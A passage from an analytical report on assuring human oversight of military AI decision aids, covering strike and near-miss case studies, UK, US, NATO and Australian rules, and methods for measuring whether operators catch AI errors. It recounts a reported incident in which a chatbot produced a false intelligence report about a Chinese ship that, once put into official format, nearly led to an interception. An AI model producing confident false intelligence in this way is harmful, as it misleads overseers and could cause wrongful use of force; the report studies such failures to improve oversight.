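The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the leaks concern a building with an old label. Both accounts may be true, but the difference matters for assurance because each calls for a different safeguard. Recent satellite images would have shown that the building was a school, whereas a report of the commander's whereabouts needs confirmation from another source close to the time of the strike.

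According to the leaked account, the false claim is that somebody or something checks that the intelligence about a site's use is current before the site goes on the strike list. Some staff seem to have thought that Maven did this check, and Palantir says it was not Palantir's responsibility. An assurance case diagram could easily have included "target data is current" in a context box. Trying to support it as a claim would probably have revealed that nobody was doing the check.

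### The Chinese ship, 2026

The software's error is easier to identify in the ship incident, although all the public evidence is journalistic. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources called it "entirely false".

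Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

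The people who received the report saw a familiar official format. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake. They had time to check, but they seem to have done so only at the last moment. An assurance case could rely on such a check only if something ensured that it happened every time.

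No inquiry into the incident has been published. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command where the manifest information originated, did not respond to CNN's questions. Nearly everything known comes from CNN's unnamed sources, and the many other articles about the incident mostly retell CNN's report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that different parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules, and that officials know of no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

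If the account is right, the claim that "an official who receives an intelligence report can tell how far to rely on it" is false. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because officials might have questioned a rough chatbot answer, but the standard format made the same answer look as if an analyst had reached the conclusion and somebody had reviewed it. A human was in the loop throughout, in the sense that an analyst asked for the answer and circulated it.

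The launcher aid could cause the same problem. Suppose an analyst accepts a flag and writes it up in the usual form, without mentioning that the aid raised it. A commander who then sees the aid's box on an image would treat the report and the box as two pieces of evidence, when both came from the same flag. Marking which statements came from the AI would help, but only if the marks were kept whenever somebody summarised or reformatted the report.

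### Tracing the error afterwards

Fogarty's investigators could compare the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded, and the Navy released a version of their report within seven weeks of the shooting. Without the recordings, the investigators would have had several sincere witnesses who remembered the aircraft descending. They would probably have concluded that the radar had failed or that the aircraft really had been descending, and they would have overlooked the display.

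The Minab error has been much harder to trace from outside the Pentagon. The analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results have not been published and the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence. Congress has tried to force disclosure. According to The Straits Times, a provision in the House defence bill would give one committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. This would achieve little while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

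The cuts to civilian-harm staff may also affect this. Under the Pentagon's 2022 action plan, their job included assessing reports of civilian deaths and passing on the lessons, as well as advising planners. If too few people do that work, many errors will never be connected to the list, flag or report that caused them. The organisation could then record few errors because it rarely looks for them, and an assurance case that cited the low count as evidence of safety would be badly wrong.

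For the launcher aid, a traceable record would contain the image, the flag, what else was on the analyst's screen, what the analyst did and how long it took, and the wording of the report that reached the commander. If the team claims it could reconstruct any wrong nomination from its records, it can test that claim by picking some old nominations at random and trying to reconstruct them.

### What case reports leave out

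Inquiries are very good at showing how a failure happened, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, because they start with the failure and usually have no count of the times the same people and equipment performed correctly.

Patriot is a partial exception, since the Defense Science Board gave some totals. About 60 Patriot units took part in the war. If every unit could have seen all 41,000 sorties, there were nearly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two shootings would be a rate of about one in 1.2 million. No unit saw every sortie, so the true rate was higher, but it was probably still tiny. At one in 1.2 million, a trial with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a shooting, so the developers could have run that trial in good faith and found nothing wrong.

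There is no such total for Minab. More than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day, but nobody has published how many others relied on old intelligence, or how many wrong entries staff removed beforehand. Palantir's new checking function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with it, but it is unclear how many.

Successes mostly go unrecorded. When an analyst notices a playground and deletes a target, no inquiry follows. The ship incident would also have stayed out of public view if several people had not talked to CNN. The four cases are on the public record because people failed, or nearly failed, to catch mistakes, so on their own they can make people seem worse at catching mistakes than they are.

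Hindsight can also make warning signs seem clearer than they were. The football pitch in the 2018 image is obvious to somebody who knows that the building was a school, but it would have been less obvious to a planner with a thousand sites to get through. The best protection is to look for judgements that people made before they knew the outcome. Captain David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, which was near the Vincennes, had judged the airliner not to be a threat. The analyst who logged changes at Minab did so about seven years before the strike. These examples show that somebody could have reached the right conclusion at the time. Even so, inquiries look for the warnings that turned out to be right. Analysts may have logged hundreds of similar notes about other sites that came to nothing, and a planner would have had to find the important one among them.

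It is also hard to tell from case reports which factor mattered most. The Tornado inquiry listed broad classification criteria, limited training, missing communications and a failed transponder. It is unclear whether fixing any one of these would have saved the crew, or whether a civilian-harm review would have changed the outcome at Minab. An assurance case that relies on correcting one factor after an accident would need some evidence that the correction was enough.

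Four cases are still enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The events of March 2003 disproved the claim that "trained crews will notice a wrong classification". But no collection of accidents could support the claim that "analysts reject nine in ten wrong flags", because accidents include only the wrong flags that got through. Accidents are most useful in an assurance case as a source of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Minab suggests one for the launcher aid, which is that a site may have held launchers when it was labelled years ago but has since become something else. The analyst's database would match the aid's flag, and both would be wrong. The team can include such sites in a trial and count how many the analysts reject.

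## What do defence rules require the case to show about people?

Defence rules could make developers test their claims about people before an accident, rather than leaving an inquiry to expose false claims afterwards. British, American and allied defence rules all call for some human involvement in military AI, but none of the main documents limits how often operators may accept a wrong output. A project team that wants its assurance case to cover this has to write its own requirement, and the British rules at least provide a place for one.

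### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, is the most useful source on people. It would cover the launcher aid, since its examples of systems in scope include software that recognises objects in surveillance images. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended good practice. Several of the most useful passages about operators contain only a "should", so they are recommendations, not requirements.

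Teams must use human-centred design, which means finding out what users need and involving them throughout the system's life. They must identify the users and their characteristics, then turn the users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, the conditions a product has to meet before the customer accepts it. They must also involve users in testing, including after a software update or model retraining.

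A claim about the launcher aid's analysts would naturally go in the acceptance criteria. If the team requires analysts on a night shift to reject at least nine in ten wrong flags (an invented figure), a trial can show whether they do, and the Ministry can refuse the aid if they don't. But the team could choose an easier criterion, such as requiring analysts to find the "reject" button within two seconds, and still comply with the directive.

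Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of which functions go to people and which to the AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also explain what people contribute to safety and provide evidence for arguments such as safety cases and legal reviews.

For the launcher aid, the team would list the jobs between the raw image and the commander's decision, such as finding the vehicle, judging what it is and checking how old the image is. It would then name who or what does each job in normal use, in a rush and when the aid is switched off. If the leaked account of the Minab strike is right, an honest analysis of this kind would have shown that no person or system was assigned to check that the intelligence was current. The analysis cannot show how well people do the jobs assigned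 to them.

The directive comes closer to requiring evidence about a whole human-machine team in its passage on collaborative training, where people and AI learn from each other's behaviour. Somebody must then assure the overall behaviour of each team. The passage would not apply to the launcher aid because the aid does not learn from its analysts, although they will certainly learn habits from it.

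The requirements on trust are weaker. The Ministry describes training as "critical" and considers it "essential" that training includes difficult cases that strain both the human and the machine, but under the directive's definitions neither word makes anything compulsory. The Ministry says only that the analysis of training needs "should" consider what users require for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

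Teams also "should" identify what sources of information an operator has besides the AI's advice, because these affect how much the advice will influence them. This ought to be compulsory for the launcher aid, because an analyst with no second source can only judge the same picture again.

The directive makes it compulsory to clearly label any document or image that AI helped to produce. British policy does not bind American analysts, but if the analyst in the Chinese ship incident had followed a similar rule, the label would have warned the report's recipients. The directive does not explain how to keep the label attached when somebody copies the content into another report.

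On command authority, the team must set out, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, the team must review both. The Ministry bases its policy on meaningful human control, which it expects people to exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers the ministry has made responsible for AI, explains this phrase mainly in terms of who is accountable and what that person has to do to meet their legal obligations. This makes it fairly clear who would answer for a wrong strike. It is less clear whether that person would have had the time and information to prevent it, and an assurance case has to address both.

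### Risk ratings that rely on the operator

Under the directive, riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Projects with a "critical" or "severe" ethical risk go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Projects with a "major" risk go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. If the risk is lower, the organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve it.

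The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". Human review will often be one of those controls. If the launcher aid's team assumes that the review will work as intended, it would base its rating on the invented figure of 8 wrong nominations by unhurried analysts, and might get approval within the Army. If analysts are hurried in service and make 23 wrong nominations, the project should perhaps have gone to someone more senior for approval, but that person will not have seen it.

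Rating the residual risk is normal practice, and without it many projects would be referred to ministers. But a team can lower its rating by relying on an untested control. It would be better to let human review lower the rating only as far as the results of a realistic trial justify.

Some uses merit special attention under the policy, including AI in "kinetic effects", which means physical attack. The launcher aid is a debatable case because it only draws boxes on pictures, but a box can lead to a strike. A sensible team would ask the Ministry's AI policy unit early and not rely on its own reading of the policy.

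The directive requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, and risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is good enough. The Ministry deliberately provides no scale for this judgement. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, but a risk owner who is asked to accept a training certificate as proof of good performance can't cite a rule that requires more evidence.

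### Older rules on human factors and safety

For military equipment and systems, JSP 936 also requires teams to follow the process in a separate policy, JSP 912. The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), which contains the guidance for that policy, applies to all defence acquisition projects and sorts concerns about people into five domains: personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health hazards, and organisational and social matters. The process starts with defining what users need and continues through acceptance tests to feedback in service.

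The foreword to the guidance points out that people have to operate equipment when they are tired, hungry, stressed or afraid. The guidance also says that many projects do not consider the user part of the system. It warns that a commercial product new to an organisation may raise more concern about training and ways of working than about equipment design. This warning applies well to a general-purpose chatbot that analysts start using for intelligence reports.

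A footnote in JSP 936 states that neither JSP 912 nor Defence Standard 00-251, which both cover human factors, specifically addresses AI. Teams therefore have to apply a process that was not written for AI. Much of it is still relevant. For example, fatigue affects an analyst's judgement regardless of whether a neural network or a colleague drew the box on the screen.

Other parts need adapting. If a team replaces the model behind the launcher aid, the aid may start to make different mistakes while the screen looks the same. Analysts who learned that the old model confused launchers with fuel trucks may not notice that the new one confuses launchers with cranes. JSP 936 partly deals with this by requiring teams to involve users in testing after retraining, but it leaves the teams to work out what to test.

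The two policies also differ on whose safety they cover. The safety domain in the JSP 912 guidance concerns people who come into contact with the system, "principally its operators and maintainers". JSP 936 requires teams to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action. A human factors specialist who followed only JSP 912 might assess whether the launcher aid strains analysts' eyes and consider the safety work complete. JSP 936 would also require the team to count the driver of the fuel truck among the people affected.

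Safety cases come under Defence Standard 00-056, which sets safety management requirements for defence systems. Under its widely quoted definition, a safety case covers a given application in a given environment. According to JSP 936, the standard defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. A given environment can include a tired crew and a queue of images, so these definitions allow plenty of evidence about people, but they do not specify how much a case needs.

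JSP 936 requires teams to include any safety risks unique to AI in the wider safety case, and to show compliance with 00-056 where appropriate. Its chapter on human and AI teams mentions safety cases only once, when discussing the allocation of functions. The chapter also covers user trials and training, but doesn't link them to the safety case. A team could therefore run a good trial of its analysts for the human factors plan, file the results with that plan, and never cite them as evidence for the safety claim that depends on them.

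### Guidance and practice in the UK

JSP 936 has two parts. Part 1 is the directive, published in its current version in November 2024, and Part 2 is meant to help teams comply with it. The Ministry said in Part 1 that it would develop Part 2 during 2024 and that preliminary guidance was available internally. That guidance included a template for describing a model, a framework for managing ethical risk and sets of assurance questions.

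Part 2 now exists in some form. The Ministry recommends a set of AI ethics playing cards to development teams, and the *Supporting Resources* list on the cards' website gives Part 2 the title "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit". *The UK's AI Principles*, another page on the site, recommends that teams start with a five-question primer in an appendix to Part 2. It also mentions a library of past projects, with the ethical concerns each one raised and how the team dealt with them, though the library may not be open to the public.

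A toolkit for ethical risk is useful, but it isn't a method for testing operators. Part 1 states specifically that Part 2 would cover ethical risk assessment, the role of the senior officers and the AI lifecycle, but its chapter on human and AI teams makes no such commitment. The Defence AI Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, written to fit JSP 936 and organised by the stages of a system's life. The law firm Burges Salmon regards it as an important indication of how the Ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

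By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office, had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer submits an annual statement on how their organisation governs AI and must support it with auditable evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence's report on these officers, they do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual systems. A statement that the Army has good processes is therefore not evidence that analysts using the launcher aid catch its mistakes.

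The report describes the Ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage", and says that turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses is still under way. The biggest challenge, which all the officers' statements mentioned, is a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. JSP 936 acknowledged that the Ministry had no set competency profiles for roles specific to AI. The shortage may make it hard for project teams to design realistic trials of operators and for risk owners to spot poor ones.

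The same report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the organisations were describing themselves. The trade body techUK (2026) was less positive, writing that oversight "remains fragmented" and often depends on the use. Its members sell to the Ministry and would benefit from simpler rules, so it is not neutral either.

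Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the directive more systematically in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026). According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, which combines extracts from the abstract with an AI-generated summary, they carried out a "structured interpretive review" of the requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, including human-AI interaction and the adequacy of evidence and argument. They conclude that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance, but implementing it will take better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations.

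A review of the requirements can show where a project is likely to get stuck, but not how many projects have got stuck there. The two areas are closely connected for the launcher aid. A team may know that it has to consider the analysts but not whether a trial with 20 analysts and 200 wrong flags (invented figures) would be adequate.

Changes to procurement may make the timing harder. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a new three-month fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products, which opened in April 2026. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million took an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months is very little time for a human trial, although the trial could take place after the award. Before the award, the team still needs a contract that lists the human acceptance criteria and gives the Ministry access to the system for testing,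 because a supplier has little reason to agree to these terms later.

There may also not be enough outside help. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a study by the research centres CETaS and CSEP based on interviews and focus groups, identified challenges in both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. Trials with human participants also have to follow the Ministry's research ethics policy, so a team that leaves them until the end of a project could easily run out of time.

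### The American rules

In the United States, the best-known rule applies only to weapons. Directive 3000.09, in the version that the Defense Department issued in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Developers must design them so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The directive does not define those levels. (What would count as evidence of them belongs to the later section on command authority.)

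Other parts of the directive are more specific. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Operators and commanders must also be trained in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

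These requirements would have been relevant to Patriot, whose crews had little practice at spotting false alarms. A trial in which crews had to catch wrong classifications would be a good way to show that a weapon meets the requirements. The directive does not specifically require such a trial, so a developer might instead submit a review of the interface and a training syllabus.

The directive probably would not apply to the launcher aid, because software that helps analysts study overhead images, away from any weapon, is unlikely to count as a weapon system. The directive would apply if a manufacturer built the same software into a weapon to point out targets to its operator. The user could make the same mistake in both settings, with the same damage to the fuel truck. JSP 936 handles this better because it covers AI across defence, including tools that only give advice.

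American teams that buy software such as the launcher aid can use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software in frequent updates. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) analyses how well existing policy would guide a hypothetical programme for targeting AI. In the testing stage, the programme has to plan how it will evaluate the system before and during delivery.

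The analysis rated the coverage of AI testing as explicit, meaning that policy directly addresses the need. But this rating depended on extra guidance from the Defense Department's AI office about AI-specific measures and the conditions in which a system will operate. The pathway's core testing guidance lacks some of the AI material a programme needs, so a programme manager who followed only that guidance could comply with it and still plan a poor test, even leaving aside the operators.

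Kapusta and colleagues proposed an assurance framework in 2025 to make such work more consistent. It has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish assurance and maintain assurance. Developers produce specific documents during the process, including an assurance plan that defines how they will maintain assurance over the system's life. Kapusta and colleagues expect clear and consistent requirements to speed up fielding, which they consider necessary for the United States to remain competitive.

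The third phase is valuable because both a model and its surroundings can change after fielding. The framework refers to operators and asks developers to document how people and AI interact, but it does not prescribe any evidence of human performance. The launcher aid's team could complete all three phases by carefully describing the analyst's role without measuring how well analysts perform it. A strict reviewer could reasonably object to the missing measurements, but the objection might not be raised if the review is rushed.

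The department's AI strategy of January 2026 also pushes for speed, and it set up a body that can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 and the testing guidance are department policy, so at least some of the requirements about operators could in principle be waived. Waiving a rule leaves the risk it was written to control unchanged, so if a waiver removes a trial of operators, the case should record that the claim about them has no support.

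### NATO, Europe and Australia

NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability bears most directly on operators, because it includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are too general for a team to work out what to measure, but a NATO review board has been developing a certification standard that should make them more testable.

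A certificate could save allies much repeated work on the software but would be less useful for claims about people. Suppose an ally has already tested the launcher aid with its own analysts. Under JSP 936, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the UK uses it. The ally's test of the model would probably still be informative, but its results with analysts would transfer only if British analysts had similar training, workloads and sources of information.

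The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, published non-binding advice on trustworthy AI in a 2025 white paper. *White paper* (2026), a research paper on transferring civilian research to defence, makes the most direct connection with assurance. It argues that the mechanisms for human-machine teaming and for governing autonomy must appear in the assurance case, as well as in the system's architecture, interfaces, documentation and monitoring. It bases this on the claim that international humanitarian law requires meaningful human control over the use of force. That goes further than the treaties, which do not use the phrase, and governments disagree about what the law implies. The recommendation does not depend on the legal claim, because wrong strikes are worth preventing whatever the law requires.

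Australia's defence scientists published a method for ethical AI in 2021. It covers who is responsible for a system, how people control it, how they can trust it, whether its use is lawful and how its actions are recorded. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes how a team applied the method to Athena AI, a system that supports targeting decisions. The developers worked with specialists in weapons law to create an assurance framework and fit the system to the Australian military's targeting process.

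The case study also includes independent human factors evaluation of Athena AI by a team from Australia's defence science organisation, which is better evidence than a developer's account of its own users. The system shows users the reasoning behind its advice, such as the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence. This gives them a chance to disagree with the AI, but only a trial can show whether they do. The example is encouraging because it shows that independent evaluation of operators is practical, but one project's choice to do it does not establish a general requirement.

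### The requirements compared

The table summarises what each set of rules requires. The British row combines JSP 936 with JSP 912, and the American weapons row refers to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

| Rules | Operators | Trust | Command authority | After fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy | Compulsory human-centred design, acceptance criteria and allocation of functions | Training should help users to calibrate their trust | Named responsibility and human involvement for each context of use | Compulsory monitoring of the AI and its environment; user testing after updates |
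| US weapons directive | Understandable interface, training and realistic tests | Training in the system's abilities and limits | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior approval for some weapons | Further testing after changes to the system |
| US assurance framework (proposal) | Description of how people and AI interact | No prescribed evidence | No prescribed evidence | A phase for maintaining assurance, based on a plan |
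| NATO principles | Appropriate interaction between people and machines | Explainability, with no measure of trust | Clear human responsibility | Ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off |
| Australian method | No fixed test; independent evaluation in the Athena AI case | A question about how people can trust the system | Questions about responsibility and control | Records of the system's actions |

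The trust column is the weakest. The rules mostly deal with trust through training and explanation, which an organisation provides to operators. They do not require the case to show what operators do when the AI is wrong. Analysts with excellent training can still accept most false flags on a night shift.

The last column is mainly about equipment. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor whether the AI still performs acceptably and whether it is still operating in the conditions for which they tested it. No similar rule requires them to monitor how often operators accept its mistakes. The process in JSP 912 includes a stage for feedback in service, where teams could reasonably collect that figure. The Ministry has committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026. That review could close much of the gap by requiring teams to measure how often operators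 accept the AI's mistakes wherever a safety claim relies on human review.

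## How can operator performance be argued and tested?

A project team that has set its own limit on how often operators may accept a wrong output still has to show that its operators stay within that limit. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a record of a session at a summit in Seoul, points out that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers do not generally check whether people do. Testers also often ignore the opposite problem, where a person overrules a machine that was right.

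Most of the methods for checking operator performance are decades old. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 912 guidance lists task analysis, allocation of function, human reliability analysis, trials and contributing to the safety case among the activities a supplier might carry out. Together, these activities can turn "the operator will catch errors" into a claim that a trial could disprove.

### Breaking the job into steps

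A task analysis splits a job into steps and records what the person needs to know at each one, how long it takes and what happens if they skip it. For the launcher aid, the steps might be to find the box on the image (10 seconds), compare the vehicle with reference pictures (40), check the date of the image (10), open and read a radar image of the same spot (60) and record a decision (20). These invented times add up to 140 seconds. If the case claims that analysts can review a flag properly in two minutes, the task analysis gives the team reason to doubt that claim before running a trial. To finish in two minutes, analysts will have to skip something, probably the radar image, because it takes longest.

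The team then has to decide which steps to automate. The software could fetch the radar image and display it beside the box, which would save much of the 60 seconds and still leave the analyst to interpret the image. It could instead combine the two images and give a single verdict, which would be even quicker but would leave the analyst with nothing independent to check the verdict against.

Richard and colleagues summarise research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. When people supervise machines remotely, the time they have to intervene is consistently one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. So if the software saves the analyst 40 seconds, there is a good case for letting the analyst use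 them for checking rather than for shortening the queue.

### Finding the ways the pair can fail

A list of steps shows what should happen. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a method for working out what could go wrong between a person and an AI system while the design is still on paper. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point in the project.)

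The team starts by drawing the activity as a diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Larwood and colleagues draw each lane as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. An arrow between the lanes means that the person or the machine is passing something to the other. The team examines each of these arrows for possible failures, using checklists that Larwood and colleagues call lenses.

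The human intent lens asks whether the person is using the output as the designer intended, or is misusing, abusing or ignoring it. The machine behaviour lens covers six properties:

- accuracy, or how often the output is acceptable
- bias, or whether the errors follow a pattern
- variability, or whether the same input gives the same output
- stability, or how much a small change in the input alters the output
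- uncertainty, or how the system handles and reports confidence
- robustness, or whether performance falls off gently at the edge of the operating envelope

The team rewrites each relevant failure in terms specific to its own system, then traces the causes backward and the effects forward through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one failure, a busy controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the aid or follow its recommendations without understanding them. The same fault can lead to opposite human errors, and a safeguard against one might make the other worse.

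For the launcher aid, the most important arrow runs from the aid's decision to draw a box to the analyst's first look at it. A bias failure might be that the aid flags one model of fuel truck as a launcher whenever the truck is under a camouflage net. The team traces this back to training pictures that included many launchers under nets but hardly any trucks. It then traces the failure forward to the analyst, who sees a long, netted vehicle with a box around it. The designer meant the box as a prompt to look closely, but a hurried analyst misuses it by accepting it as an identification.

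If the unit hears about the problem, analysts may start rejecting every long vehicle under a net, including the real launchers. This is disuse, and it would replace wrong nominations with missed launchers. The trial should include both netted trucks and netted launchers, and the team should run it again after telling the analysts about the weakness. In the assurance case, this failure is a defeater for the claim that analysts reject wrong flags.

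Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing, and their single worked example does not show that teams who use the method find more failures than teams who don't. The method also doesn't estimate how often a failure will happen, so a team can use it to decide what to test but still needs to run the tests.

### Setting the pass mark

A requirement for a whole system often combines human and technical performance, and the JSP 912 guidance says that teams will then need to work out the human part. Suppose the risk owner will tolerate 5 wrong nominations per 1,000 vehicles (an invented figure). The aid raises 38 wrong flags per 1,000 vehicles, so analysts can accept at most 5 of those 38, or 13%. The guidance also asks for "threshold and objective measures of performance", meaning the minimum the customer will accept and the level it would like. Here the threshold could be 13% and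 the objective 5%.

This criterion isn't enough by itself, because analysts could meet it by rejecting every flag. It needs a second one, such as rejecting no more than 5% of true flags. Both should specify the conditions, including the shift, the time per image and the sources available. The team also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average across analysts or to each analyst. A unit could accept 10% of wrong flags on average while one analyst accepts 40%, and that analyst will sometimes be on duty alone.

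### What to measure

The most direct measure is the wrongful acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 2025) used it in a US military trial of software that cues operators to possible threats by circling them in sonar images of the sea floor. They calculated the rate for each person and called it misuse. They also measured disuse, the share of correct cues that people rejected.

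Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate a person's ability from their readiness to say yes. As Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain, sensitivity (d′) reflects how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence they want before they report a target. The standard formulas, applied to the analyst's review of flags, are:

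d′ = z(share of true flags accepted) − z(share of false flags accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true flags accepted) + z(share of false flags accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Unhurried analysts accept 95% of true flags and 20% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of −0.4. Hurried analysts accept 95% and 60%, for a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.9. In this invented example, hurry makes analysts worse at telling launchers from trucks and more inclined to accept flags. A radar image could improve sensitivity, whereas an instruction to reject doubtful flags would shift the criterion but make analysts miss some launchers.

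These measures do not reflect the consequences of a mistake, since accepting a fuel truck beside a school counts the same as accepting one in an empty desert. The formulas also assume that judgements of launchers and trucks are equally spread out. Smith and colleagues had too few targets to check this assumption, so they used a different index of sensitivity.

Workload measures show how hard people have to work. The best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, asks them to rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. Testers can also use eye tracking, or give people an extra task and measure how much worse they do it. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a US Army tool that creates this kind of load by giving people several tasks at once. The experimenter can automate any of the tasks and choose how reliable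 the automation is. Low workload is not necessarily a good result, because an analyst who accepts every flag without looking will also report it.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Testers commonly measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions, such as how old the last image was. This would reveal an analyst who never checks dates. However, analysts who know where to look but haven't memorised the answer can score poorly, and the test will miss an analyst who knows the image is old and accepts the flag anyway.

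Operators' confidence can matter too. In undersea threat detection, operators rate how confident they are in each call, and commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Smith and colleagues therefore measured whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The team needs analysts' unaided judgements to find out whether they fail on the same images as the aid. One group of analysts could judge the images without the aid's boxes, while another group sees the boxes. The team can then measure how far the analysts' errors overlap with the aid's by comparing the first group's error rates on images that the aid got right and images that it got wrong. The difference between the two groups on the aid's wrong flags shows how much the boxes mislead people.

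Having each person answer twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice, takes fewer people than using separate groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. They had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation that was sometimes wrong. But the launcher aid's analysts see the box before they answer, so separate groups would be more realistic.

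### Why tables of human error transfer poorly

Human reliability analysis assigns error probabilities to tasks, so engineers can estimate how often people will fail at them without running a trial for each one. Its first methods appeared between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. In one of the earliest, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a specialist breaks a job into steps that either succeed or fail, looks up a nominal error probability for each step, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts instead from a set of predefined task types and adjusts for conditions that make errors more likely.

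For the launcher aid, the calculation might start with a 5% chance of misjudging an image and multiply it by 4 for time pressure, giving 20%. In the invented example, hurried analysts accept 60% of wrong flags. The multiplier may be reasonable, but the 5% is the error rate for ordinary images, not for the aid's mistakes.

THERP can account for one failure making another more likely, because it includes conditional error probabilities as well as basic ones (*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, 2025). But its tables could not have included the probability of a human error given that a particular neural network was wrong. Even if somebody measured that probability, the figure could be out of date as soon as the developer retrained the model.

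According to *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), the standard methods also treat workload, time pressure and experience as fixed multipliers, although these factors interact and change during an event. For example, an analyst using an AI aid might become less careful about the next flag after a long run of correct ones. The standard methods also have no built-in way to represent how team members influence each other. This would make the Vincennes case hard to model, because one mistaken report affected how the rest of the crew interpreted what followed.

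*TEAM-SimHRA* proposes simulating whole teams with language models, which could be an inexpensive way to look for possible failures. Helmer and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody yet had a validated way to model human-machine teams. A project citing simulated analysts as evidence should therefore first show that they make the same mistakes as real analysts on the same images.

Human reliability analysis is still useful for deciding where to spend a limited testing budget. If a rough estimate suggests that misidentifying a truck is a hundred times more likely to cause a wrong nomination than misreading the date, the team should test truck identification in the trial.

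### How many wrong outputs a trial needs

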